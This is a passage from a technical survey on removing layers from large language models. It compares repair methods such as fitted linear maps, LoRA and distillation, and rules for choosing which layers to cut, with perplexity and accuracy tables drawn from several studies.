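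Engineers can also apply the map and then train the model. Su and colleagues did this with 200 steps of LoRA training on C4, a collection of web text. The combination narrowed the differences between good and bad choices of layers but did not remove them. On Llama, the better choice still had 16% to 30% lower perplexity.

Training the map alone can work nearly as well as training the whole shortened model. Shopkhoev and colleagues compared the two on a shortened LLaMA-2-7B, using about 164 million tokens each time. Perplexity fell from 22.4 to 5.4 when they trained only the map and to 4.9 when they trained the whole shortened model. Average accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.4% with the map alone and to 64.7% with the whole shortened model, compared with 67.5% for the original model.

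### Distillation

Distillation gives the student more to learn from at every token than ordinary fine-tuning, where the only target is the actual next word. One form compares internal vectors by squared error, and another compares output probabilities by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}} = \lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert_2^2 \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

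Here $h$ and $\hat{h}$ are the teacher's and student's vectors at matching points, and $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities the teacher and student assign to word $v$. Wu and colleagues use both losses to make an emulator behave more like the layers it stands in for.

Which student is better can depend on the loss used to compare them. In the tea-and-coffee model, the teacher's final vector was (4.6, 3) and the shortened model's was (4.4, 2), which gives a squared error of 1.04 and a KL divergence of 0.037. A student with the final vector (3.6, 2) would have a larger squared error of 2, but its KL divergence would be zero because its two scores differ by 1.6, as the teacher's do, and so give the same probabilities.

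In the LinearPatch experiments, Chen and colleagues trained only the patch matrix and compared two losses. Matching the teacher's output probabilities gave an average perplexity of 19.6, while matching its internal vectors gave 29.7. They attribute the weaker result to overfitting. To save space, they stored only the teacher's 100 most probable words at each position.

*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), which introduced NVIDIA's Minitron method of pruning and distilling, recommends training the shortened model to match the original's internal states as well as its outputs when much of the depth has been removed, and its outputs alone otherwise. NVIDIA did not follow this advice in its best-documented deep cut.

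### NVIDIA's Minitron line

Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, cut Llama 3.1 8B from 32 layers to 16 by deleting one contiguous block. They lacked Meta's training data, so they first fine-tuned the full model on about 100 billion tokens of their own data to make it a better teacher. They then trained the shortened model on 94 billion tokens, using only the KL loss on outputs. For comparison, they made a second model of the same size (4.5 billion weights) by keeping all 32 layers but narrowing them.

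| | Full model | 16 layers | 32 narrower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.3 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 81.8 | 73.2 | 76.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.6 | 16.8 | 41.2 |
| Average speed-up | 1× | 2.7× | 1.8× |

Even after 94 billion tokens of repair training, the mathematics score had fallen far more than the others. Further training that included mathematics and code recovered much of that ability. The 16-layer model then scored 71.1 on GSM8K in a different test format, compared with 79.8 for the narrowed model and 83.8 for Meta's instruction-tuned version.

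Repair on this scale takes a lot of computation. *UniComp* (2026) estimates that preparing the teacher and distilling the 16-layer model took about 140 hours on roughly 256 GPUs.

NVIDIA has since applied the method to hybrid models, which replace most attention parts with Mamba, a way of carrying information along a text with less computation. NVIDIA counts each Mamba, attention or MLP part of these models as a layer, so the layer counts aren't comparable with Llama's. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes reducing a reasoning model from 12 billion weights to 9 billion by cutting its 62 layers to 56 and then narrowing the model. The team first compared three depths after 6 billion tokens of distillation each. Average reasoning accuracy was 51.5% with 56 layers, 47.4% with 54 and 44.9% with 52. The team chose 56, though longer training might have reduced those differences.

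Distillation then used about 60 billion tokens after the depth cut and 76 billion after the narrowing. The finished model performed about as well as its 12-billion-weight parent on most benchmarks. In *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B*, NVIDIA describes cutting this model further, from 56 layers to 42, again with narrowing and distillation. This removed six Mamba layers and eight MLP layers but kept all four attention layers.

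According to *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), NVIDIA's newest compressed model keeps all 88 of its parent's layers but trims the experts, parallel MLPs of which the model uses only a few for each token. Repairing the model took distillation on 120 billion tokens.

### Preparing a model before the cut

A developer who is still training a model can prepare it to lose layers later. With LayerDrop, Fan and colleagues do this by skipping each layer at random with probability $p$ during training. In a model of $N$ layers, an average of $N(1-p)$ are active at each step. A developer who wants $r$ layers in the end would therefore set

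$$p = 1 - \frac{r}{N}$$

A model trained with a layer-drop rate of 0.2 still worked after being cut from 16 layers to 8, although a cut of that size would call for a rate of 0.5. Fan and colleagues recommend 0.5 only for very small final models.

"Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout" compares deleting every other layer with two alternatives. The first tests many combinations of layers on held-out data and keeps the best one. The second learns a separate drop rate for each layer during training and keeps the layers with the highest scores. Both gave only marginal gains over deleting every other layer.

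A 16-layer language model trained with LayerDrop had a perplexity of 20.78 when cut to 8 layers without repair, and further fine-tuning lowered this only to 20.56. At full depth, perplexity was 18.3 with LayerDrop and 18.7 without it. A LayerDrop version of the text-analysis model RoBERTa, cut to six layers and then fine-tuned for the task, scored 82.9% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A six-layer RoBERTa trained from scratch scored 82.3%, and DistilBERT, a distilled model of the same depth, scored 81.6%. The advantage was less reliable at three layers, where the LayerDrop model scored lower than the one trained from scratch on two of four tasks.

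The original LayerDrop models had at most a few hundred million weights, and the method is applied during training, so it can't help someone who downloads a finished model. Later work still aims to get several sizes from one training run. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) criticizes earlier pruning methods for needing a separate distillation for every size, and it trains a router, a small component that selects what each size keeps. NVIDIA used a router of this kind to choose the shape of its 4-billion-weight model.

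### Which repair is worth the cost?

| Repair | Weights that change | Text used | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReplaceMe map | One matrix | 8,000 samples | No training for the least-squares version |
| LinearPatch with distillation | One added matrix | 10 million tokens | 30 minutes on one processor |
| Training the ReplaceMe map | One matrix | 164 million tokens | 80,000 steps on one processor |
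| Minitron, 32 layers to 16 | All | 194 billion tokens, including the teacher's | About 140 hours on 256 processors |

When up to about a quarter of the layers are removed, a fitted map is the sensible first step, because it takes almost no compute and an engineer can discard it if it makes the model worse. Training the map or using LoRA is worthwhile when perplexity remains high and a single processor is available for longer. Removing half the layers calls for large-scale distillation, which only makes sense for a model that many people will use.

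### Signs of a failed repair

A repair can fit its calibration text without restoring the model. Chen and colleagues compared their untrained patch with LLM-Streamline, which trains a small new network to replace the missing layers. Each method repaired a copy of LLaMA-2-7B with seven layers removed, using text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | Full model | Trained network | Untrained patch |
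|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (used for the repair) | 5.5 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| C4 (web pages) | 7.0 | 17.1 | 14.6 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly news) | 22.5 | 47.0 | 46.0 |

The trained network did better in the first row but worse on both of the other collections, so the first row alone is a poor basis for choosing a method. On LLaMA-3-8B, the trained network failed even on the repair text, where its perplexity reached 383. Chen and colleagues, who ran the rival method themselves, attribute its poor results to the new network's random starting weights.

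Benchmarks have the same weakness if the calibration data resemble the test. Shopkhoev and colleagues fitted one map on training questions from SciQ, a science quiz, and another on general instructions. The shortened model scored 89% on SciQ's test questions with the first map and 86% with the second. The higher score is useful to someone who needs a science-quiz model, but it doesn't show that the first map restored more of the original model.

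An average can also hide a serious loss. The LLaMA-2-7B model that kept 92.5% of its average score barely changed on MMLU, from 46.8% to 46.4%, but fell from 41.6% to 25.2% on a test of Chinese idioms. On another of the ten tests, which has three possible answers, it scored 33.0% both before and after the cut. The full model was only guessing on that test, so the unchanged score raised the average without showing that the repair had preserved anything.

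## Choosing layers by measurement, and how even spacing compares

There are about 10.5 million ways to remove 8 layers from a 32-layer model. Su and colleagues needed about 1.2 seconds to test each shortened version of Llama-3.1-8B on one graphics processor, so testing every combination would take about 146 days. Even spacing avoids the search by ignoring what the layers do. Other rules use a faster measurement on some calibration text to guess which layers can be removed with the least harm. In October 2026, Su and colleagues computed the best choice for several models, which showed for the first time how far off those guesses were.

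### An early comparison on BERT

Sajjad and colleagues compared five ways to drop layers from BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which have 12 layers each. They deleted the top layers, the bottom layers, the middle layers, alternate layers from the top down, or the layers that changed their input least. They then fine-tuned each shortened model on seven language-understanding tasks.

Deleting from the top worked best when four or six layers had to go. These are the average changes in score over the seven tasks, in points:

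| Top layers removed | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.3 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −2.0 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| 6 | −2.9 | −1.6 | −1.8 |

Deleting from the bottom was the worst strategy on every model. Alternate deletion, the study's closest match to even spacing, had mixed results. Removing layers 9 and 11 did less harm than removing 11 and 12, but removing six alternate layers caused a large drop in performance. Sajjad and colleagues suspect the drop occurred because the deletions reached the lower layers.

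The results of the other two strategies depended on the model. Removing the middle two layers lowered BERT's score by only 0.97 points but badly damaged XLNet. The similarity test worked poorly in BERT, where it picked layers 3 and 5, and well in XLNet, where it picked layers 9 to 11.

Deleting the top layers may not work as well for models that write text. In the models Sajjad and colleagues tested, the top layers specialise in the original training task, such as filling in missing words, and the researchers replaced that task with classification. A text generator still has to predict words after layers are removed, so it may need its top layers more.

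### How much does a layer change its input?

*ShortGPT* (2024) applies the similarity idea to large language models with a score called Block Influence. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for layer $i$:

$$BI_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{X,t}\,\frac{X_{i,t}^\top X_{i+1,t}}{\lVert X_{i,t}\rVert_2\,\lVert X_{i+1,t}\rVert_2}$$

$X_{i,t}$ is the vector for token $t$ before the layer, and $X_{i+1,t}$ is the vector after it. The fraction is their cosine similarity, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the tokens in the calibration text. The engineer deletes the layers with the lowest scores, all at once. One run of the full model produces every score, and Su and colleagues found that the selection took one second on Llama-3.1-8B. *ShortGPT* reports keeping up to about 90% of a model's performance with about 25% fewer parameters.

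The tea-and-coffee model from the first section shows what the score can miss. The full model gives "tea" a probability of 83%. The last column is the KL divergence from the full model, so a higher value means more damage.

| Layer deleted | Block Influence | Probability of "tea" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0077 | 69% | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.0161 | 92% | 0.037 |
| 3 | 0.0022 | 73% | 0.029 |

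Block Influence correctly ranks layer 3 as the least harmful to remove, but it puts the other two in the wrong order. Layer 1 changes the direction of the vector less than layer 2 does, but both later layers compute their updates from what layer 1 added. Block Influence misses that effect because it compares only a layer's own input and output.

Cosine similarity also ignores length. A layer that doubled every number in the stream would have a Block Influence of zero. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimDiff*, therefore add a measure of the size of the change. They tried two versions, where $H_j$ and $H'_j$ are the vectors for token $j$ before and after the layer, $N$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the length of the vectors:

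$$D_{\text{squared}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \lVert H'_j - H_j \rVert_2^2 \qquad\qquad D_{\text{absolute}} = \frac{1}{Nd}\sum_j \lVert H'_j - H_j \rVert_1$$

The squared version gives extra weight to tokens that the layer changes drastically, while the absolute version reflects the typical change. The final importance score mixes one of them with Block Influence:

$$I = \alpha\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-D}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{BI}{2}$$

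A short search picks the mixing weight $\alpha$ that gives the lowest perplexity on 100 calibration passages. Chen and colleagues compared the scores on Llama-3.1-8B by average accuracy on eight tasks. The full model averaged 62.8%.

| Layers removed | Block Influence | SimDiff, squared | SimDiff, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56.5% | 56.6% | 56.2% |
| 6 | 52.8% | 53.0% | 52.7% |
| 8 | 36.8% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
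| 10 | 39.2% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| 12 | 38.7% | 38.8% | 41.2% |

Up to six layers the choice of score hardly matters. Between six and eight, Block Influence loses 16 points and SimDiff loses four.

Chen and colleagues' criticism of Block Influence is more convincing than their replacement, SimDiff. With 12 layers removed from Mistral-7B, perplexity was 1,833 with Block Influence, 1,131 with the squared version of SimDiff and 48 with the absolute version. They describe both versions as stable, but a model with a perplexity of 1,131 is broken. Removing 12 layers from Qwen2.5-0.5B gave a perplexity of 10,916 with Block Influence and 208 with SimDiff, yet accuracy was similar, at 32.2% and 33.9%. Some of their results for Qwen2.5-3B match those for Qwen2.5-1.5B to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

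### Removing one contiguous block

Another family of rules, including the one Gromov and colleagues use, removes a single block of adjacent layers. *Ghosted Layers* (2026) describes the version in LLM-Streamline, which picks the block whose input and output are most alike. To remove $n$ layers, the engineer starts the block at

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\,\cos(h_{a-1},\, h_{a+n-1})$$

A 32-layer model has only 25 blocks of eight consecutive layers, and one run of the full model is enough to compare them all. ReplaceMe selects its block with a cosine rule of this kind, which took eight seconds in the timings by Su and colleagues.

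Results can change sharply with the number of layers removed. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested both similarity rules on Llama-3.1-8B without repair. The full model's average perplexity over three text collections was 8.5. With seven layers removed, it was 67 for Block Influence and over 2,000 for LLM-Streamline's block. With nine removed, it was over 2,000 for Block Influence and 183 for the block. Removing LLM-Streamline's block of nine layers did far less damage than removing its block of seven, so a good similarity score is no substitute for running the shortened model.

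### Deleting one layer at a time

*SLEB* (2024) takes a more direct approach and tests actual shortened models. The version Su and colleagues describe works like this:

1. Delete each remaining layer in turn, measure perplexity on the calibration text, and put the layer back.
2. Permanently delete the layer whose absence did the least harm.
3. Repeat both steps on the shortened model until $n$ layers are gone.

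For a model with $L$ layers, the number of tests is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(L-k)$$

Removing 12 of 32 layers one at a time takes 318 tests, or about six minutes on Llama-3.1-8B. Shortened LLaMA uses a faster "one-shot" method, which tests the removal of each layer once, then deletes the $n$ layers whose individual removal did the least harm. This takes 32 tests, but it doesn't account for how removing some layers changes the harm from removing others.

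Greedy removal measures the damage again after each deletion, but it never puts a deleted layer back. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Deleting layer 27 alone did the least harm, followed by layer 10 and then layer 11, so both greedy and one-shot selection removed 27 and 10, for a perplexity of 15.454. Removing 10 and 11 would have given a slightly lower 15.428. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the best pair to remove doesn't always include the layer that does the least harm when removed alone.

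### Shapley-style estimates

Ding and colleagues borrow an idea from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides the result of a group effort among its members. A layer's share is the average improvement from adding it to many different sets of other layers. If $u(S)$ is the quality of a model that keeps only the layers in $S$, they estimate

$$\phi_i \approx \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\big[u(S_q \cup \{i\}) - u(S_q \setminus \{i\})\big]$$

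Quality here means the full model's perplexity divided by the shortened model's, so a score of 1 means the shortened model is as good as the original. Computing exact Shapley values for 32 layers would require testing all $2^{32}$ subsets of layers, or about 4.3 billion models.

To save time, they test 8,000 random sets and train a small neural network to predict the quality of any other set, then apply it to another 80,000. The whole process took about 30 minutes for LLaMA-2-7B on an older processor. They estimate that testing those 80,000 sets directly would take hundreds of hours.

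Each random set keeps 30, 27, 24, 21 or 18 of the 32 layers, so the result is not strictly a Shapley value, which would weight every set size equally. The restriction helps because the small network predicts well only for sets like those in its training data. The network explained about 94% of the variation in quality among similar sets, but only 25% when many of the test sets kept 12 to 16 layers.

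Without repair, perplexity for LLaMA-2-7B on WikiText-2 was:

| Layers removed | Block Influence | Greedy (SLEB) | Shapley-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7 | 14.2 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 36.4 | 19.5 | 18.9 |
| 9 | 82.0 | 27.5 | 24.6 |
| 12 | 158.0 | 58.1 | 38.1 |

The Shapley-style estimate helps most when many layers are removed, though not in every case. With 12 layers removed from LLaMA-3-8B, the model pruned this way had a perplexity of 305 on WikiText-2, compared with 127 for greedy removal, but it did better on the other two text collections. The method still gives each layer a single score and removes the lowest-scoring ones, so two layers that can substitute for each other may both score low and both be removed.

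### Testing every combination

Su and colleagues made exhaustive testing possible by grouping adjacent layers into pairs, so Llama-3.1-8B has 16 groups to choose from instead of 32 layers. They tested every way to remove up to six groups from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B, and up to four from Qwen3-14B. Including a finer-grained check on Qwen3-1.7B, they tested about 53,000 shortened models, both with and without ReplaceMe's linear repair.

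For each set of removed groups $S$, they recorded $c(S)$, the increase in average loss per token. They then separated the damage that each group causes alone from the extra damage that groups cause together. For two groups $i$ and $j$, the interaction is

$$\mu(\{i,j\}) = c(\{i,j\}) - c(\{i\}) - c(\{j\})$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. Groups A and B are neighbours, and C is much higher in the stack.

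| Groups removed | Increase in loss | Sum of the individual increases | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | | |
| B | 0.12 | | |
| C | 0.15 | | |
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.22 | +0.18 |
| A and C | 0.26 | 0.25 | +0.01 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 0.27 | +0.03 |

One-shot selection would remove A and B because removing either one alone raises the loss less than removing C, but removing A and C together raises it much less than removing A and B together. Sets of three or more groups can also have interactions beyond the pairwise ones. If removing all three groups raised the loss by 0.65, the individual and pairwise terms would explain 0.59, and the remaining 0.06 would be the three-way interaction. This breakdown is called a Möbius decomposition.

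In the real models, Su and colleagues found two patterns. The first is that a few groups are *critical*, meaning that removing even one more than doubles perplexity. Llama had 3 critical groups out of 16, Qwen3-14B had 3 out of 20, Qwen3-1.7B had 4 out of 14, and Gemma had 5 out of 17. They were usually at the start of the model, and every optimal set kept all of them. Removing two critical groups does less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, but only because the model has already failed after losing one.

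The second pattern is that removing nearby non-critical groups costs more than removing distant ones. The extra cost fades with distance. The fitted curves fall to about 37% of their starting value over 2.9 layers in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama, and beyond about 10 layers the interaction is close to zero. (The example from Ding and colleagues goes the other way, since their best pair was adjacent, so this is a tendency rather than a law.)

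The cause of this interaction is unclear. Removing neighbouring layers may push the residual stream further from what the next layer received in training, but the interaction remained when Su and colleagues replaced the missing groups with their average updates. There was some evidence that neighbouring layers do similar work, so removing both leaves neither to compensate for the other. That explanation fitted Llama and Qwen3-1.7B but not Gemma.

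A contiguous block contains as many close neighbours as possible, so without repair it does badly. This is how much higher perplexity was with the best possible block than with the best possible set:

| Model | 3 groups removed | 4 groups | 5 groups | 6 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 28% | 77% | 588% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64% | 252% | 512% | 447% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 34% | 76% | 190% |
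| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 18% | not tested | not tested |

When four or more groups were removed, the best set always consisted of two or three separate runs of layers. Greedy removal found the best set for 13 of the 20 combinations of model and number of groups removed. One-shot selection was less reliable because groups that do little damage when removed alone tend to be close together. With four groups removed, it gave a perplexity 33% above the optimum on Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it on Gemma.

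### Repair reverses the answer

When a linear map replaces the missing layers, the best set to remove becomes a single block or nearly so. One map covers a whole run of adjacent layers, so its fit accounts for the extra damage from removing neighbours together. In the invented example, the map might reduce the loss increase for A and B from 0.40 to 0.17. A and C would need two maps, which might only reduce theirs from 0.26 to 0.21, making A and B the better pair to remove.

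The perplexities below are for the largest cuts that Su and colleagues tested exhaustively:

| Model and layers removed | Full model | Best set without repair | Same set, repaired | ReplaceMe's block, repaired | Best set with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 12 of 28 | 26.5 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 99.5 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 12 of 34 | 32.0 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 149.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 12 of 32 | 13.7 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 94.0 | 35.1 |
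| Qwen3-14B, 8 of 40 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 21.3 | 19.1 |

On Qwen3-14B, the set of layers chosen for use without repair performed worse after repair. But a block is not automatically a good choice either, and the hard part is finding the right one. On Gemma, ReplaceMe's cosine rule picked layers that gave nearly three times the perplexity of the best set. Across the 18 reported combinations of model and cut size, the best block was the overall optimum in 9 and within 5% of it in 13.

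Su and colleagues propose two ways to choose which layers to remove when the model will be repaired afterward. The first is a version of greedy removal that fits and applies the repair before each test. Removing 12 layers from Llama-3.1-8B this way took 384 seconds, compared with 343 for ordinary greedy removal. Over eight test settings, leaving the repair out of the search raised perplexity by 19% on average, even though every final model received the same repair. On the 64-layer Qwen3.8-27B, however, removing 16 layers gave almost the same perplexity with either version, at 13.3 and 13.2.

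The second method scores blocks without testing any shortened models. After repair, some error $\delta_t$ remains in the stream at each token $t$. The score weights that error by the gradient $g_t$, which measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each entry of the stream:

$$s = \sum_t (g_t \cdot \delta_t)^2$$

Suppose $g_t$ is (0.5, 1). An error of (0.2, −0.1) scores zero because the effects of its two components on the loss cancel out. The error (0.1, 0.1) scores 0.0225, although it is smaller. Cosine similarity cannot distinguish harmless errors from harmful ones. The block with the lowest gradient score was within 5% of the best at 19 of 22 block lengths, while the block chosen by the cosine rule was within 5% at only 2. Selection took 33 seconds.

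Lower perplexity did not always mean better answers. Su and colleagues removed 8 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers by several rules, applied the same type of repair each time, and measured average accuracy on five multiple-choice tasks:

| Rule | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 13.7 | 72.4% |
| Block Influence | 39.4 | 59.5% |
| Cosine block | 40.4 | 57.2% |
| Greedy, repair left out of the search | 23.6 | 56.2% |
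| Greedy, repair included | 22.6 | 55.4% |
| Greedy, repair included, scored on task questions | 34.6 | 61.2% |

Among the rules that used only WikiText to choose layers, the two with the worst perplexity had the best accuracy. Scoring the search on questions from the tasks' training data instead improved accuracy but raised perplexity. The same approach worked for MMLU. A greedy search scored on 285 validation questions removed a quarter of Llama's layers and kept accuracy at 67.6%, compared with 68.4% for the full model.

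### How much searching is worthwhile?

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, argue that the choice of calibration data and scoring target matters more than the search method. They ran seven search methods on three models with about 8 billion weights, without repair. When they removed seven layers from Llama 3 8B using a task-based score, the extra time bought little:

| Search | Time | Average accuracy (full model 74.6%) |
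|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 9 minutes | 58.0% |
| Greedy | 54 minutes | 60.7% |
| Evolutionary | 59 minutes | 57.6% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 71 minutes | 60.9% |
| Beam search, which keeps several candidate sets at each step | 3 hours 51 minutes | 60.1% |

More searching can make the shortened model worse on text that wasn't used to choose the layers. With nine layers removed from Llama 3.1 8B, greedy removal had a slightly lower perplexity than one-shot removal on C4, the dataset used to choose the layers (21.7 compared with 22.7), but a much higher perplexity on LAMBADA (93.3 compared with 41.0).

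Changing the target had far larger effects on perplexity. With nine layers removed from Qwen3 8B by one-shot selection, average perplexity was 32 when layers were scored by perplexity on C4 and 54,071 when they were scored by success on commonsense questions. Accuracy on reasoning tasks differed little, at 54.7% and 53.3% respectively. Kim and colleagues changed the data and the scoring method together, so we can't tell which caused the differences.

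With nine layers removed from Qwen3 8B under the task-based score, however, Bayesian optimisation reached 60.6% accuracy and one-shot selection only 53.3%, so "search adds little" is too strong as a general conclusion. Kim and colleagues also used only one random seed for each test and didn't include Gemma, the model on which Su and colleagues found one-shot selection furthest from the optimum. They could compare their methods only with each other, because they didn't know the best possible result. Greedy removal still seems to be usually enough, with a slower method justified only if it does better on the model in question.

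### Where does this leave even spacing?

None of these 2026 comparisons includes an evenly spaced baseline. Su, Kim, Ding, Chen, Yun and their colleagues all compare measured rules only with each other, so it is unclear how even spacing would do against them on current models. Su and colleagues stored the loss of every set of layers they tested, and some of those sets must be close to evenly spaced. Their data could answer part of the question, but they don't report that comparison.

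The closest recent evidence comes from *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026), which compares three measured rules with random removal over 15 combinations of model and task. With 10% of the layers removed, random removal did best, losing 4.1% of the original score on average. With 15% removed, it lost 5.9%, while one measured rule lost 2.4% and the other two lost 15.1% and 19.6%. Choosing layers by measurement can therefore do worse than choosing them at random. Random removal differs from even spacing, however, because it can delete the first layer or long runs of consecutive layers.

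Comparing the layers that different rules choose gives some idea of where even spacing might go wrong. Ding and colleagues list the nine layers each of their methods removed from LLaMA-2-7B. The last row shows the uniform rule applied to all 32 layers, numbered from 0 on the assumption that their lists are too.

| Rule | Layers removed |
|---|---|
| Block Influence | 21–29 |
| Greedy | 8, 12–15, 22–25 |
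| Shapley-style | 10–12, 18, 21, 23–25, 27 |
| Even spacing | 3, 6, 10, 13, 17, 20, 24, 27, 30 |

Only even spacing removes layers 3 and 6. Removing such early layers is its most obvious weakness, because critical layers are usually near the start. Keeping the first layer isn't enough if the next few are also critical. Xiao and colleagues keep two layers at each end, which helps but may not protect every critical layer.

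Even spacing has an advantage when there is no repair, because it keeps deletions apart. If the curves that Su and colleagues fitted to pairs of groups hold for single layers, moving two deletions from one layer apart to four apart would reduce their interaction by about 37% in Llama and 64% in Gemma. Yun and colleagues also found that spreading deletions over different parts of the model can help a lot. When they removed seven of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, the model's average perplexity was 28 with their method and above 180 with each of the three rules they compared it with.

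But the best unrepaired sets remove two or three runs of adjacent layers and leave long stretches between them intact. Evenly spaced removal breaks up those stretches, so its advantage over removing a single block does not show that even spacing is the best way to choose layers.

The case for even spacing is much weaker with a linear repair, because even spacing leaves many separate gaps, which is nearly the opposite of the layout that worked best in the exhaustive tests. Longer training might make up for a poor choice of layers, but nobody in these studies tried that with evenly spaced layers.

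### A procedure for choosing

1. Decide on the repair and on the abilities the model must keep. Choose calibration text or questions that match, and set aside different ones for the final test.
2. Delete each layer on its own and measure the damage. Protect any layer whose removal doubles perplexity. This takes one test per layer.
3. If there will be no repair, use greedy removal on the remaining layers. Don't force the deletions into one block.
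4. If the repair is a linear map, include it in every test of the greedy search. For cuts of up to about a quarter, the gradient score is a faster way to pick a block.
5. If calibration text or computing time is unavailable, use even spacing but reserve several layers at the start. The number is a guess without the tests in step 2.
6. Whatever the method, test an evenly spaced model of the same size, with the same repair, as a control. It costs one extra test, and if the measured choice can't beat it, the measurement wasn't useful.

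## How many layers to keep

The savings from dropping layers grow steadily with the number removed, but performance can fall abruptly. A model may keep its exam scores with a fifth of its layers gone, then fall to the level of guessing after losing a few more. It may lose the ability to work through a hard mathematics problem much earlier. No retention rate is safe for every model and use, so an engineer has to find one by testing.

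### What a given rate saves

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Inside each layer the MLP widens the stream to 14,336 numbers. The attention part computes a key and a value for each token, 1,024 numbers each, which later tokens consult. One layer therefore contains

$$\underbrace{2 \times 4096^2 + 2 \times 4096 \times 1024}_{\text{attention: 42 million}} + \underbrace{3 \times 4096 \times 14336}_{\text{MLP: 176 million}} \approx 218 \text{ million weights}$$

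Dropping layers doesn't shrink the embedding table and output head, which together have 1.05 billion weights. Each layer has 0.218 billion, so a copy with 24 layers has 24 × 0.218 + 1.05, or about 6.3 billion weights. That is 78% of the original 8.03 billion, although the copy keeps 75% of the layers.

The model also stores the keys and values of every token it has processed. At 16 bits per number, this cache takes 4 KiB per token in each layer, so going from 32 layers to 24 shrinks it from 128 to 96 KiB per token. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the cache shrinks from 16 GiB to 12 GiB.

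Speed is harder to predict. When a model generates text for one user, it spends most of the time reading weights from memory. Each new token requires reading all the layers and the output head, but only one row of the embedding table. The "expected" column below gives the ratio of weights read on that assumption.

| Layers kept | Weights | Size at 16 bits | Cache per token | Expected speed-up | Measured |
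|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.0 billion | 16.1 GB | 128 KiB | 1× | 1× |
| 28 | 7.2 billion | 14.3 GB | 112 KiB | 1.13× | |
| 24 | 6.3 billion | 12.6 GB | 96 KiB | 1.30× | about 1.3× |
| 20 | 5.4 billion | 10.8 GB | 80 KiB | 1.54× | 1.49× |
| 16 | 4.5 billion | 9.1 GB | 64 KiB | 1.87× | 1.91× |

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports the measurement for 24 layers, along with a 20% to 25% drop in memory use. Chen and colleagues measured the 20-layer figure in their SimDiff tests, and Hu and colleagues measured the 16-layer figure. The simple estimate does well, with one exception. Shrestha and colleagues report a speed-up of 1.1 to 1.15 times after removing only two layers from models with 28 and 32 layers. That is at most about 7% of the layers, too few for the removal alone to explain the speed-up.

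### A flat stretch, then a fall

The best-known retention curves are those of Gromov and colleagues. They removed one contiguous block at a time and chose it with a version of the cosine rule. For a block of $n$ layers starting at layer $\ell$, their angular distance is

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_T^{(\ell)} \cdot x_T^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x_T^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x_T^{(\ell+n)}\rVert}\right)$$

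where $x_T^{(\ell)}$ is the vector entering layer $\ell$ at the last token of a passage. They used the last token because it is the only one that can draw on the whole passage. A distance of 0 means the same direction, 0.5 a right angle and 1 the opposite direction. In the tea-and-coffee model, the vectors before and after layer 2 are 0.057 apart. The final distance is an average over many passages, 10,000 of them in the comparison of whole models.

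They tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights and 32 to 80 layers. After each cut they repaired the model by training LoRA corrections on 164 or 328 million tokens of C4 web text, with the model's own weights stored in 4 bits, so every experiment fitted on one 40-gigabyte processor. On MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, scores stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing:

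| Models | Share of layers removed at the fall | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45–55% | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 65% |
| Phi-2 | 25% | 75% |
| Qwen family | 20% | 80% |

BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, gave similar curves. Repair raised the scores only modestly and allowed slightly more layers to be removed before the fall. Larger and deeper models generally tolerated more removal. Gromov and colleagues suggest that small models may have less redundancy because of how long they were trained, or that deep models have more layers to spare.

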